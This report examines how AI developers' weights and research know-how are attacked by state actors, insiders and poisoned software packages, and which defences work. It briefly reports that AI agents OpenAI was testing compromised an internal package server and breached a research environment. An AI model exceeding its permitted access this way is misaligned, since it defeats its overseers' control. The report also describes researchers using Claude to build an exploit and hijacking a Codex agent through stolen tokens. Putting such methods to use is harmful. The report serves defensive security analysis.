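Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker, set out to build a product that met class A1. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart. MacKenzie and Pottinger date the idea to 1981 and a working prototype to 1984. Full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well and the team believed the product could earn the rating, but Digital cancelled it before it went on sale.

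By then the computer Digital had designed the kernel for was slow and expensive compared with the company's newer models. To save development time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and prospective customers complained. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations. American export rules would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that the market was too small and that cancelling the product made more business sense than selling it at a loss. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

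Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating. The company sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version and never broke even. When it considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over a B3 rating, so Honeywell gave up further formal work. Government buyers contributed to the weak demand by asking for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waiving the requirement, because secure products cost more and lagged behind ordinary ones.

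The years of work that high assurance required explain much of the failure, but size made things worse. The VAX kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, several times as much code as seL4, and its unfinished formal specification would have exceeded 12,000 lines. Evaluation came after development, and *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes it as time-consuming and costly for vendors. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from the project on minimization, among other subjects.

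An AI developer that builds software to guard its own weights does not need buyers for it, so delay is a bigger problem than the lack of a market. Digital took about eight years to go from the idea to full field tests, and an AI developer would replace its models and hardware several times in that period. If the software supported only last year's processors, it would have the same kind of problem as the VAX kernel, which lacked Ethernet support, and researchers would look for ways around it.

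### Assurance that costs no speed

Some kinds of assurance take much less work. In C and C++, a mistake can make a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers have long used such errors to take control of machines. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects a program unless it can establish that the program uses memory correctly, so each successful compile proves this one property. Engineers can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe", which need closer review.

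Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 percent of vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Its *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share had fallen below 20 percent. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. New code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws, so once engineers stop adding memory errors, ordinary repairs gradually reduce the number that remain.

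According to the same report, Google's engineers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Engineers may have chosen Rust for newer and tidier parts of the system, which would make it look better in the comparison, and Google was judging its own programme. Still, the figures are good evidence that a company can remove a large class of flaws without slowing down.

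Memory-safe languages offer a narrow guarantee. Klein and colleagues point out that a kernel written in one can still misbehave, although it reports a controlled error where a C program might crash at random. Rust also won't stop an engineer from giving the whole company access to a directory of checkpoints. AI developers may gain less from Rust than Google did with Android, because they write much of their research code in Python, which is already memory-safe. Their memory errors are more likely to be in the underlying C and C++ libraries, drivers and firmware, much of which comes from other companies.

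### A small strict core

These costs suggest that AI developers should keep the part that guards the weights small and strict, and let everything else change fast. A company might encrypt the stored weights and give the decryption key to one small program. Every request for the weights would go through this program, which would release them only to approved machines and keep a record. At the rates for seL4, proving such a program correct would take roughly 8 to 15 person-years if it had 10,000 lines, which a large developer can afford. Engineers could still change the chat interface or the billing system many times a day, because a flaw there would not give anyone the key.

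IFP's proposal similarly recommends hardening every interface through which anyone, including staff, can reach the weights, and limiting how much data can pass through. Each interface also has to stay simple, or the strict core will grow with every feature researchers request.

The rule is hardest to follow for software that must handle the weights to do its job. seL4 runs device drivers, which operate hardware, as ordinary programs outside the kernel, so a faulty driver need not crash the kernel. But code moved out of the kernel can still be part of the trusted computing base, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge about the software that allocates memory. The driver for a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, manages the memory that holds the decrypted weights. The GPU also runs firmware, built-in software from the manufacturer, which the developer usually cannot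 inspect in full or replace. Both the driver and the firmware are large, and a serious flaw in either could expose the weights, however carefully the company has proved its own program correct. Hardware that uses encryption to hide the weights from a machine's administrators can reduce the amount of software the developer must trust, but the developer must still trust the chip's firmware.

Distributed training across thousands of processors is even harder to secure, because the training program has to read and change every weight. Researchers rewrite that program all the time, so the code with the fullest access to the weights also changes fastest. A company could hardly make the program small and tightly restricted without stopping the research.

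An AI developer could instead guard the boundary of the cluster. Researchers would run whatever code they liked inside, and a small program at the exit would decide what could leave. This follows the second Bell–LaPadula rule, under which a program may read the secret but may not write it anywhere less protected. Researchers still need to get measurements, error messages and samples of the model's output, so some program has to be allowed to make exceptions. The military designers had the same problem and called such programs "trusted subjects". The developer's program would need as much scrutiny as the kernel, and it would not stop someone inside the boundary from altering the model.

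## How do state-backed attackers get in, and what part do insiders play?

A security checkpoint at the edge of a training cluster can stop an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account, but it is much less effective against the engineer who maintains it or an intelligence service that has recruited that engineer. States use ordinary hacking whenever it works, since it is cheap and hard to trace. When it fails, they have more alternatives than criminals do and can keep trying for longer.

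### What a state adds to ordinary hacking

A criminal who finds a zero-day usually wants to make money from it before someone fixes the flaw, while an intelligence agency can keep it for years and use it once, against a target that justifies losing it. Some states can also use the law to learn about flaws. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, which may be well before a fix exists. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks from China, although it inferred this largely from the timing.

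A state also has legal power over suppliers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a Chinese supplier asked to help could hardly warn its foreign customers. American law lets the government compel American cloud and telephone companies to hand over foreigners' messages, usually in secret. An AI developer therefore has to consider which governments can give orders to the companies that make its chips, run its data centres and maintain its software.

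State agents can also gain physical access, for example by copying the data on a laptop left in a hotel room during a conference, or by planting a device in an office. Their government can protect them with diplomatic cover or bring them home before the police reach them.

States also recruit people who already have access, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former employees with looking up private information about Saudi government critics for the Saudi government. Courthouse News reported that a go-between arranged meetings with Saudi officials and that the employees received cash and a luxury watch. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships and was not authorised to see users' private information, according to the radio station WCBE (2019), which also reported that prosecutors put his payments at up to $300,000. A jury convicted him in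 August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges. The maximum of $300,000 is 3 percent of the $10 million that RAND allows for an ordinary operation by a leading state.

### Google and Operation Aurora

Google announced in January 2010 that it had lost some of its intellectual property in an attack from China the month before, and that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted. It gave few technical details, and no official inquiry into the break-in has been published. Further details come from press reports, mostly based on anonymous sources, and from security firms that studied the attackers' software.

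The New York Times reported in April 2010 that the theft began with an instant message containing a link, sent to a Google employee in China. Opening the link gave the attackers control of the employee's computer. Security firms found that the wider campaign exploited a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. The intruders moved from the employee's computer to those of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then to a repository that held the source code of Gaia, the system that checked passwords for most of Google's services.

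Google said one aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had accessed only limited information about two accounts. In 2013, current and former American officials told the Washington Post that the intruders had also accessed a database of court orders authorizing surveillance. If so, China could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching.

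The attackers needed a zero-day only to get in. After that, they exploited the common assumption that a computer on a company's internal network belongs to someone who can be trusted. Google responded by replacing that assumption with a system called BeyondCorp, which its engineers described in 2014. Under BeyondCorp, the office network gives a computer no special rights, and an employee at headquarters connects to internal services in the same way as one in a café. Each request goes through a proxy that checks who the employee is, whether the device is in the company's inventory and whether it has current security updates. A separate program then decides whether the employee may use the service from that device.

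Moving to BeyondCorp took Google years. It had to build a reliable inventory of its devices, adapt its internal applications, and study network traffic to find out whose work the move would disrupt before moving them. Afterwards, an intruder who took over one laptop could reach only what its owner could. But an insider still passes BeyondCorp's checks, which test whether a request comes from the right person on a healthy machine.

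### The stolen key at Microsoft

When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other parts of the service accept the token if the signature is valid, without asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can therefore sign tokens in other people's names.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that American investigators link to the Chinese government, had such a key by May 2023 and used it to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published findings that show how several ordinary mistakes combined.

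Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process had caused a large outage, without having an automatic replacement ready. Nothing alerted staff that the old key still worked. A consumer key should not have opened government mail anyway, but Microsoft's engineers had brought the two kinds of account closer together in 2018, and the mail software did not check which kind of key had signed a token. Microsoft also failed to notice the forged tokens. The State Department caught them because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had and its analysts had written their own rule to flag unusual access to mail.

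Microsoft still did not know how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It later found no evidence of a dump that contained the key, but it corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The group may have got the key in 2021, when it compromised the laptop of an engineer from a company that Microsoft had bought. If so, the group either waited about two years to use the key or spent that time working out what it could do.

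The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, such as automatic key replacement. It also advised Microsoft to put off new features until it had made substantial security improvements, and noted that Bill Gates had told staff much the same in 2002. These findings are stronger evidence about development speed and security than the complaints at OpenAI, because investigators could question Microsoft and several of its competitors. But they come from a single case, and the Board had no measure of how much effort new features had drawn away from security.

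According to the Board, researchers have also linked Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, fourteen years earlier. A developer that encrypts its weights has its own key to protect, possibly from attackers with that much experience.

### The known cases at AI developers

Nobody has publicly proved that a state was behind any of the following four cases. But national security experts told RAND that few state operations become public, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that no state was involved.

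The early 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messages shows how hard it can be to tell whether an attacker works for a state. OpenAI took the intruder for a private individual, but a competent intelligence service would want to give that impression. The company did not ask the FBI, which might have recognised the methods. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that executives also said nothing in public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners.

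Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, told the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government out. The memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked other information, but he says the dismissal was political. The company says his security concerns played no part and that it had dealt with the intrusion before he joined.

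In a similar case in late October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included business contact details for some customers and partners and a set of basic user account records. That confirms a breach but does not settle whether Cathedral reached the Slack channels. Cathedral's chief executive did not answer questions from Reuters.

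Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, already had access to the secrets he stole. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the prosecution's figure as more than 500 files, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that a later indictment raised it to more than 1,000. The files covered chips, networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

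While still at Google, Ding negotiated with one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said that an intern used his identity card during one of his trips to China so that he seemed to be in the office. BeyondCorp could do little to stop this, because Ding was a real employee using a company laptop. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reported his lawyers' argument that many of the documents were open to a wide range of staff and contractors. The jury did not accept this as a defence, but if it is true, Google had left the files about as exposed as OpenAI's company-wide channels.

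In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that the judge had thrown out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files. The trade-secret convictions stand. The judge sentenced him in September to a day less than a year in prison, and according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the acquittal ruling. Still, the theft went on for a year at a company with one of the best security teams in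 the world.

The most recent case has not come to trial. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no security camera at the time, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), but nearby cameras allegedly showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, close to the room almost a dozen times. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that he was allegedly filmed looking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

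Prosecutors at first stressed the engineer's Saudi connections. They said that a member of the royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported that their filing left open whether he wanted to help himself, a foreign government or both. In November they told the court they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A few days later, on 24 November, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. Engineers often have such material for their work, so its presence does not by itself prove theft.

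The judge ordered Alfozan's release that day on a $1 million bond. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, the judge said there was "no spy story" at present. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for more time.

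### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Whoever planted the recorder was after conversation, which may contain the one idea a competitor is missing. No limit on outgoing data will catch a stolen conversation, because the file is too small. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a transcript of an hour's meeting takes up about 50 kilobytes. Two terabytes of weights are about 40 million times as large.

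In a study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such ideas algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better way to clean training data, a cheap way to improve a finished model, or a way to make it run faster. Based on data from 2012 to 2023, such advances have together roughly halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A stolen insight can also improve every model the thief later trains, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which soon goes out of date.

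How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is awkward to steal. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a compact idea, and experts at RAND's workshop thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call. More valuable insights do not seem to be larger, so a company can't count on its best ideas being the hardest to steal.

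A company can also keep its weights on a few servers and ban them from laptops, but it can't confine ideas this way because they are in people's heads, slides and chat messages as well as in code. Six of the study's 44 attack vectors are new, including drawing information out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. Workshop participants worried most about such human methods. They also judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because those attacks depend on the defender's mistakes.

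The study therefore defines a second scale, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same five classes of attacker. Each ISL builds on the measures for protecting weights at the corresponding level.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on key devices | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
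| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people; no personal devices for research; software that looks for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel | Reshapes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent; nobody in more than one top compartment; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site | Security comes first even during an outage |

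A company can choose a different level on each scale. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas at ISL2 if it thinks spies want the weights more. The levels rest on the judgement of 20 experts, who agreed about the basics and the danger from insiders but disagreed about the upper levels. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Hardly any of the experts disputed that the strictest measures would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

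### Controls on staff and what they cost

Need-to-know access is the most useful of these controls, because it works even if nobody can identify the disloyal employee. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of passing it on in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 86 percent if 2,000 people know the secret, but only about 5 percent if 50 do. A state that learns who the 50 are can concentrate on them, but the company can also protect 50 people more carefully than 2,000.

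Dividing work into compartments means that researchers learn less from one another. Someone who is stuck on a problem can't ask a colleague in another compartment who solved it last month, and may not know that the colleague exists. The problem is worse in AI research because a new model combines work on data, architecture and training, so somebody has to see the work in several compartments. Compartments also reduce the number of people who could notice a safety problem. The RAND study includes protected channels for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but these help only if people can see enough of the work to notice a problem.

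Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access may unintentionally reveal restricted material to staff who are not cleared for it. In the recorder case, prosecutors say Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI's employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such an assistant should have only the permissions of the person asking, and it should log their questions.

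Under two-person approval, an engineer who wants the raw weights files a request, and a colleague must approve it before the system issues a credential that expires within hours. An attacker who controls a random 1 percent of accounts has about a one in 10,000 chance of controlling both accounts in a given pair. The risk is higher in practice, because a colleague who receives thirty requests a day will stop reading them before approving. A thief with a signing key like the one taken from Microsoft could also impersonate both people, unless each approval depends on something the thief can't forge, such as a separate hardware key. Two-person approval also slows work, which matters most in an emergency, when an engineer who has to repair a failing service at night must first wake someone else.

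Monitoring might have caught Ding, who spent a year uploading files from Google's network to a private account. But when spies are rare, most of the people that monitoring flags will be innocent. Suppose a company of 5,000 people has five spies, and its software flags 80 percent of spies and 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 100 innocent people. The company then has to investigate all of them discreetly and fairly, and researchers who feel watched may leave for a competitor.

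The leading companies are now hiring people with experience of such investigations. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta houses its most advanced AI group in a building that other staff cannot enter. These physical measures mainly control who can enter a room. Alfozan was already inside the building, though according to prosecutors he was not authorised to enter the conference room.

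### Limits on screening

Companies have good reason to check that applicants are who they claim to be. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November 2026 that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups might put pressure on employees after they join, which no check at the time of hiring can rule out. For example, an authoritarian government could put pressure on a loyal researcher through parents who live in that country.

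Refusing to hire people from particular countries would generally be illegal. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser notes that federal and California law prevent OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires citizenship or a security clearance. But most work at AI developers is not classified, and a company can't obtain clearances for its staff on its own initiative. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants.

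Export controls restrict which foreigners may see certain technology, but they treat permanent residents like citizens. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before he copied his first file. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan became one in 2020, and his lawyers said he was about to become a citizen.

A ban would also exclude many skilled researchers. By 2024, China was producing almost half of the world's top AI researchers, and many researchers at American companies were born abroad. Nationality is a poor guide to loyalty as well, since spies can use money or threats to recruit American citizens such as Abouammo.

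## How does code reach the machines that hold a model, and how is that path attacked?

A spy agency that can't recruit an engineer may still get much of the engineer's access by tampering with software the engineer installs. This is called a supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches its target through software or hardware the target gets from others. AI developers are exposed to such attacks because their machines run a lot of outside code.

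### From a laptop to a server

Suppose an engineer wants the serving program to handle long prompts faster. AI developers don't publish their pipelines in full, but most software companies use similar steps.

An engineer writes a change on a laptop that also holds outside libraries, a coding assistant and credentials for the company's repository. The company trusts the laptop to send only what the engineer wrote. An attacker who controls the laptop can read all the code the engineer can read and propose changes in the engineer's name.

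The engineer then submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Automated tests run and a second engineer reads the change before it goes in. The company relies on the reviewer's attention and on the repository's rules about who may approve changes. Someone who can impersonate both engineers, or switch off those rules, can add code to the serving program. The tests are a less obvious weakness because they usually run the proposed code before anyone has approved it. The machines that run them should therefore hold no valuable credentials.

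Next, a build server fetches the approved code and the libraries it needs, then turns them into a runnable program. The company has to trust every library, the compiler and the build server. An attacker who controls the build server can add code to every program built there, and no reviewer will see it. The pipeline then signs the program with a secret key so that other machines can check that it came from the company and hasn't been altered since. The signature does not protect against earlier tampering, and anyone who steals the key can sign their own programs.

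Finally, a deployment system copies the program to the serving machines and starts it under an account that is allowed to read the weights. An attacker who controls this system can skip all the earlier steps and start their own program there.

### SolarWinds and xz

SolarWinds sold a program called Orion that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company's build server and installed a program there. When a build of Orion began, the program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, a hidden way in, and put the original back when the build finished. Engineers who looked in the repository saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the result as usual. As many as 18,000 customers installed updates containing the backdoor from March 2020 onwards. The attackers used it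 against far fewer, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December, after the attackers had broken into FireEye too.

The xz backdoor was in the source material itself. xz is a free compression tool that many versions of the Linux operating system include, and for years one volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements in 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and should accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on a machine through SSH, the standard tool for remote logins. Most of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the release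 archive, not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor five weeks later because logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, but the years of preparation suggest that a state was behind the attack.

### Poisoned packages at OpenAI and Mistral

The attacks that have reached AI developers this way were much easier to detect. Engineers get many of their libraries from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and anyone who takes over a popular package there can reach thousands of companies within hours.

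In early 2026 attackers hijacked the npm account of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used package, and published two poisoned versions. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. SecurityWeek reported that the versions were available for only a few hours. In that time, one of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran one of them. The workflow had access to the certificate that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, which a thief could use to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or altered its software. It replaced the certificate and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

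Three days after that deadline, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building web applications. The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which the security firm Wiz attributed to a group known as TeamPCP. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* gives TanStack's explanation. The attackers opened a pull request that made TanStack's automated system run their code with privileges meant for the project's own code. This let them plant files in a cache that builds reuse. They then read a temporary publishing token from the memory of a build machine and used it to upload their packages. They did not steal any npm passwords or need anyone to approve a change.

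Installing one of these packages also started a program that searched for credentials for code repositories, cloud services and key stores. The program then used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other packages. IT-Administrator's *Hunderte npm- und PyPI-Pakete mit Malware infiziert* reports that it also wrote itself into the settings folders of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and VS Code, a popular editor, so it remained after the engineer removed the package. Wiz found that it checked GitHub every minute and could try to delete the user's files if someone revoked a stolen token. Victims should normally revoke credentials first, but here that could trigger the deletion unless they had already isolated the machine.

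The malware reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company said the attackers got into some of the internal repositories those employees could use and took "limited credential material", but no other code or information. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows apps. OpenAI did not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials, but it treated them as exposed and replaced them. Mac users had to update their apps again by 12 June. OpenAI also changed all the credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of new code.

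OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm but has not published the firm's findings, so the claim that the damage was limited rests on the company's word. Its explanation of how the malware got in is more convincing because it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI had known about the weakness for at least a month. After the Axios attack, it had begun to introduce settings that reject very new packages, but the two devices did not have them yet.

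The campaign also affected the French developer Mistral. Attackers published infected versions of the software kits that customers use to connect to Mistral's models, and each stayed online for about three hours. The npm versions did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version ran malicious code on Linux as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral (2026) traced the compromise to one engineer's device and said that its infrastructure was unaffected.

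Victims may not learn for months what an attacker took with a stolen credential. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported in September that someone had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec. The token belonged to a former employee's account.

### Hacktron's way into OpenAI's repository

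Hacktron's researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse, rather than tampering with anything that OpenAI's engineers installed. The forum passed certain kinds of uploaded photo to an image library called libheif. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), the library's maintainers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not labelled the change as a security fix, and the Linux version that the forum used still had the flaw. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers built an image that let them run their own code on the forum's server.

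The second flaw was OpenAI's. The forum's server held tokens for people who had logged in with their OpenAI accounts, and these tokens also worked on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the tokens belonged to employees, and at least one employee had connected Codex to the company's GitHub repositories. On 25 July 2026, less than 72 hours after starting, the researchers told that employee's Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's monorepo.

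OpenAI has confirmed the main points, including both flaws. It revoked the tokens and reduced what such tokens could do. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reported that the researchers could read files in the monorepo and had stopped to avoid seeing sensitive material. OpenAI said its review of GitHub had found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. This is compatible with the researchers' account, because OpenAI was describing only what they did read. rootxharsh and colleagues also believed they could have reached employees' Slack messages and email through ChatGPT, but they didn't test this and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

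The pull request would have added the researchers' names to a documentation file, and nobody accepted it. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's review would have stopped an attacker, because an attacker would have disguised a harmful change as routine work. If OpenAI's automated tests run proposed code on machines with useful credentials, an attacker could also have succeeded without approval, just by opening a pull request, as happened at TanStack. Hacktron's change contained no code to run, so it did not test this.

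OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the flaw in its sign-in system. It also pointed out that its reward programme excluded the forum from testing. A company can have good reasons to exclude a server that another firm runs, but an intelligence agency would ignore the exclusion.

### Which defences would have worked?

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each of the main defences would have stopped three of these attacks, assuming everyone involved used it properly. None of the defences would have kept Hacktron's researchers from reading code, because they used an account that was allowed to read it.

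| Defence | SolarWinds | xz | TanStack packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with a one-week wait | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated builds | Probably | No | Yes |
| Signed provenance | No | Possibly | No |
| Reproducible builds | Yes | No | Probably |
| Two-person review | No | Possibly | No |
| Servers that refuse unapproved programs | No | No | On servers, not laptops |

To pin a library, a company records the exact version it has approved and that version's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The build then rejects anything else. Many companies also keep approved copies on an internal server, called a mirror, and cut their build machines off from the public registries. These measures work well when someone notices the attack quickly. The security firm Socket's scanner flagged the malicious TanStack versions within six minutes of publication, so a company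 that waited a week before accepting new versions would have avoided them. Waiting a week would not have helped against xz or SolarWinds, because those attacks went unnoticed for longer.

Waiting to install updates also delays fixes. Slow updates kept the xz backdoor out of most Linux machines, but an out-of-date library let Hacktron into the forum. A company therefore needs a way to decide which repairs are urgent and approve them quickly. A package mirror is also a valuable target because every build accepts packages from it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised an internal package server.

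An isolated build runs on a fresh machine that has no internet connection, uses only inputs listed in advance, and shuts down for good afterwards. The malicious program on SolarWinds' build server could not have stayed there for months, although the attackers might have infected the template for new machines instead. Isolation also rules out a cache that strangers can write to, which TanStack's attackers needed. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which was in the listed inputs.

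Provenance is a signed record of which source code and which build system produced a program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework Google started in 2021, grades provenance by level. At Build Level 1 a record exists, at Level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it, and at Level 3 the builds are isolated from one another and cannot reach the signing key. An early draft had a fourth level that required two-person review, but the first full version left it out.

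The TanStack packages had valid Level 3 provenance. The security firm StepSecurity explained that provenance confirms which pipeline made a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". Level 3 is supposed to prevent one build from planting files in another's cache, so TanStack's builds arguably did not deserve the rating, but a customer who checked the signature could not have known that. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that it happened again in August, when attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

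Provenance helps against an attacker who has to bypass the pipeline. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral's poisoned Python package matched no change in the company's repository and no run of its release process. A customer who required provenance would have rejected it. Requiring provenance would also have made it harder for Jia Tan to add a script to the xz archive without also adding it to the public code.

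In a reproducible build, the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Separate systems can then build the same program and compare the hashes. If an attacker has tampered with the build on one system, its hash will differ from the others. This is the best defence against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, which later began to build its own software in several separate environments. But engineers have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and the order in which a machine lists its files. The comparison also fails if every system uses the same malicious input. For example, every system would have produced the same backdoored xz, and a malicious compiler used on all of them could alter every copy in the same way.

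Two-person review is the main protection against a disloyal engineer or a stolen laptop. It works only if the reviewer approves the exact code that is merged, since otherwise the author can add something after the review. Review would not have helped SolarWinds, whose repository was clean. A second maintainer might have questioned Jia Tan's changes, though nobody can spot malicious code by reading a compressed test file. Review is weakest when a change updates an outside library, because the reviewer sees a new version number and rarely reads the thousands of lines behind it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI now also uses Codex and other tools to check changes.

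These checks don't help if someone can start a program on a server without passing them. Google addresses this with Binary Authorization for Borg, which it described publicly in 2019. Before Borg, the system that starts programs on Google's servers, runs a program, it checks the program's provenance against a policy for that service. The policy can require that a second person reviewed the code and that Google's own build system compiled it. If the program fails the check, Borg doesn't run it. Engineers can override this in an emergency, but the system records the override so that others can examine it.

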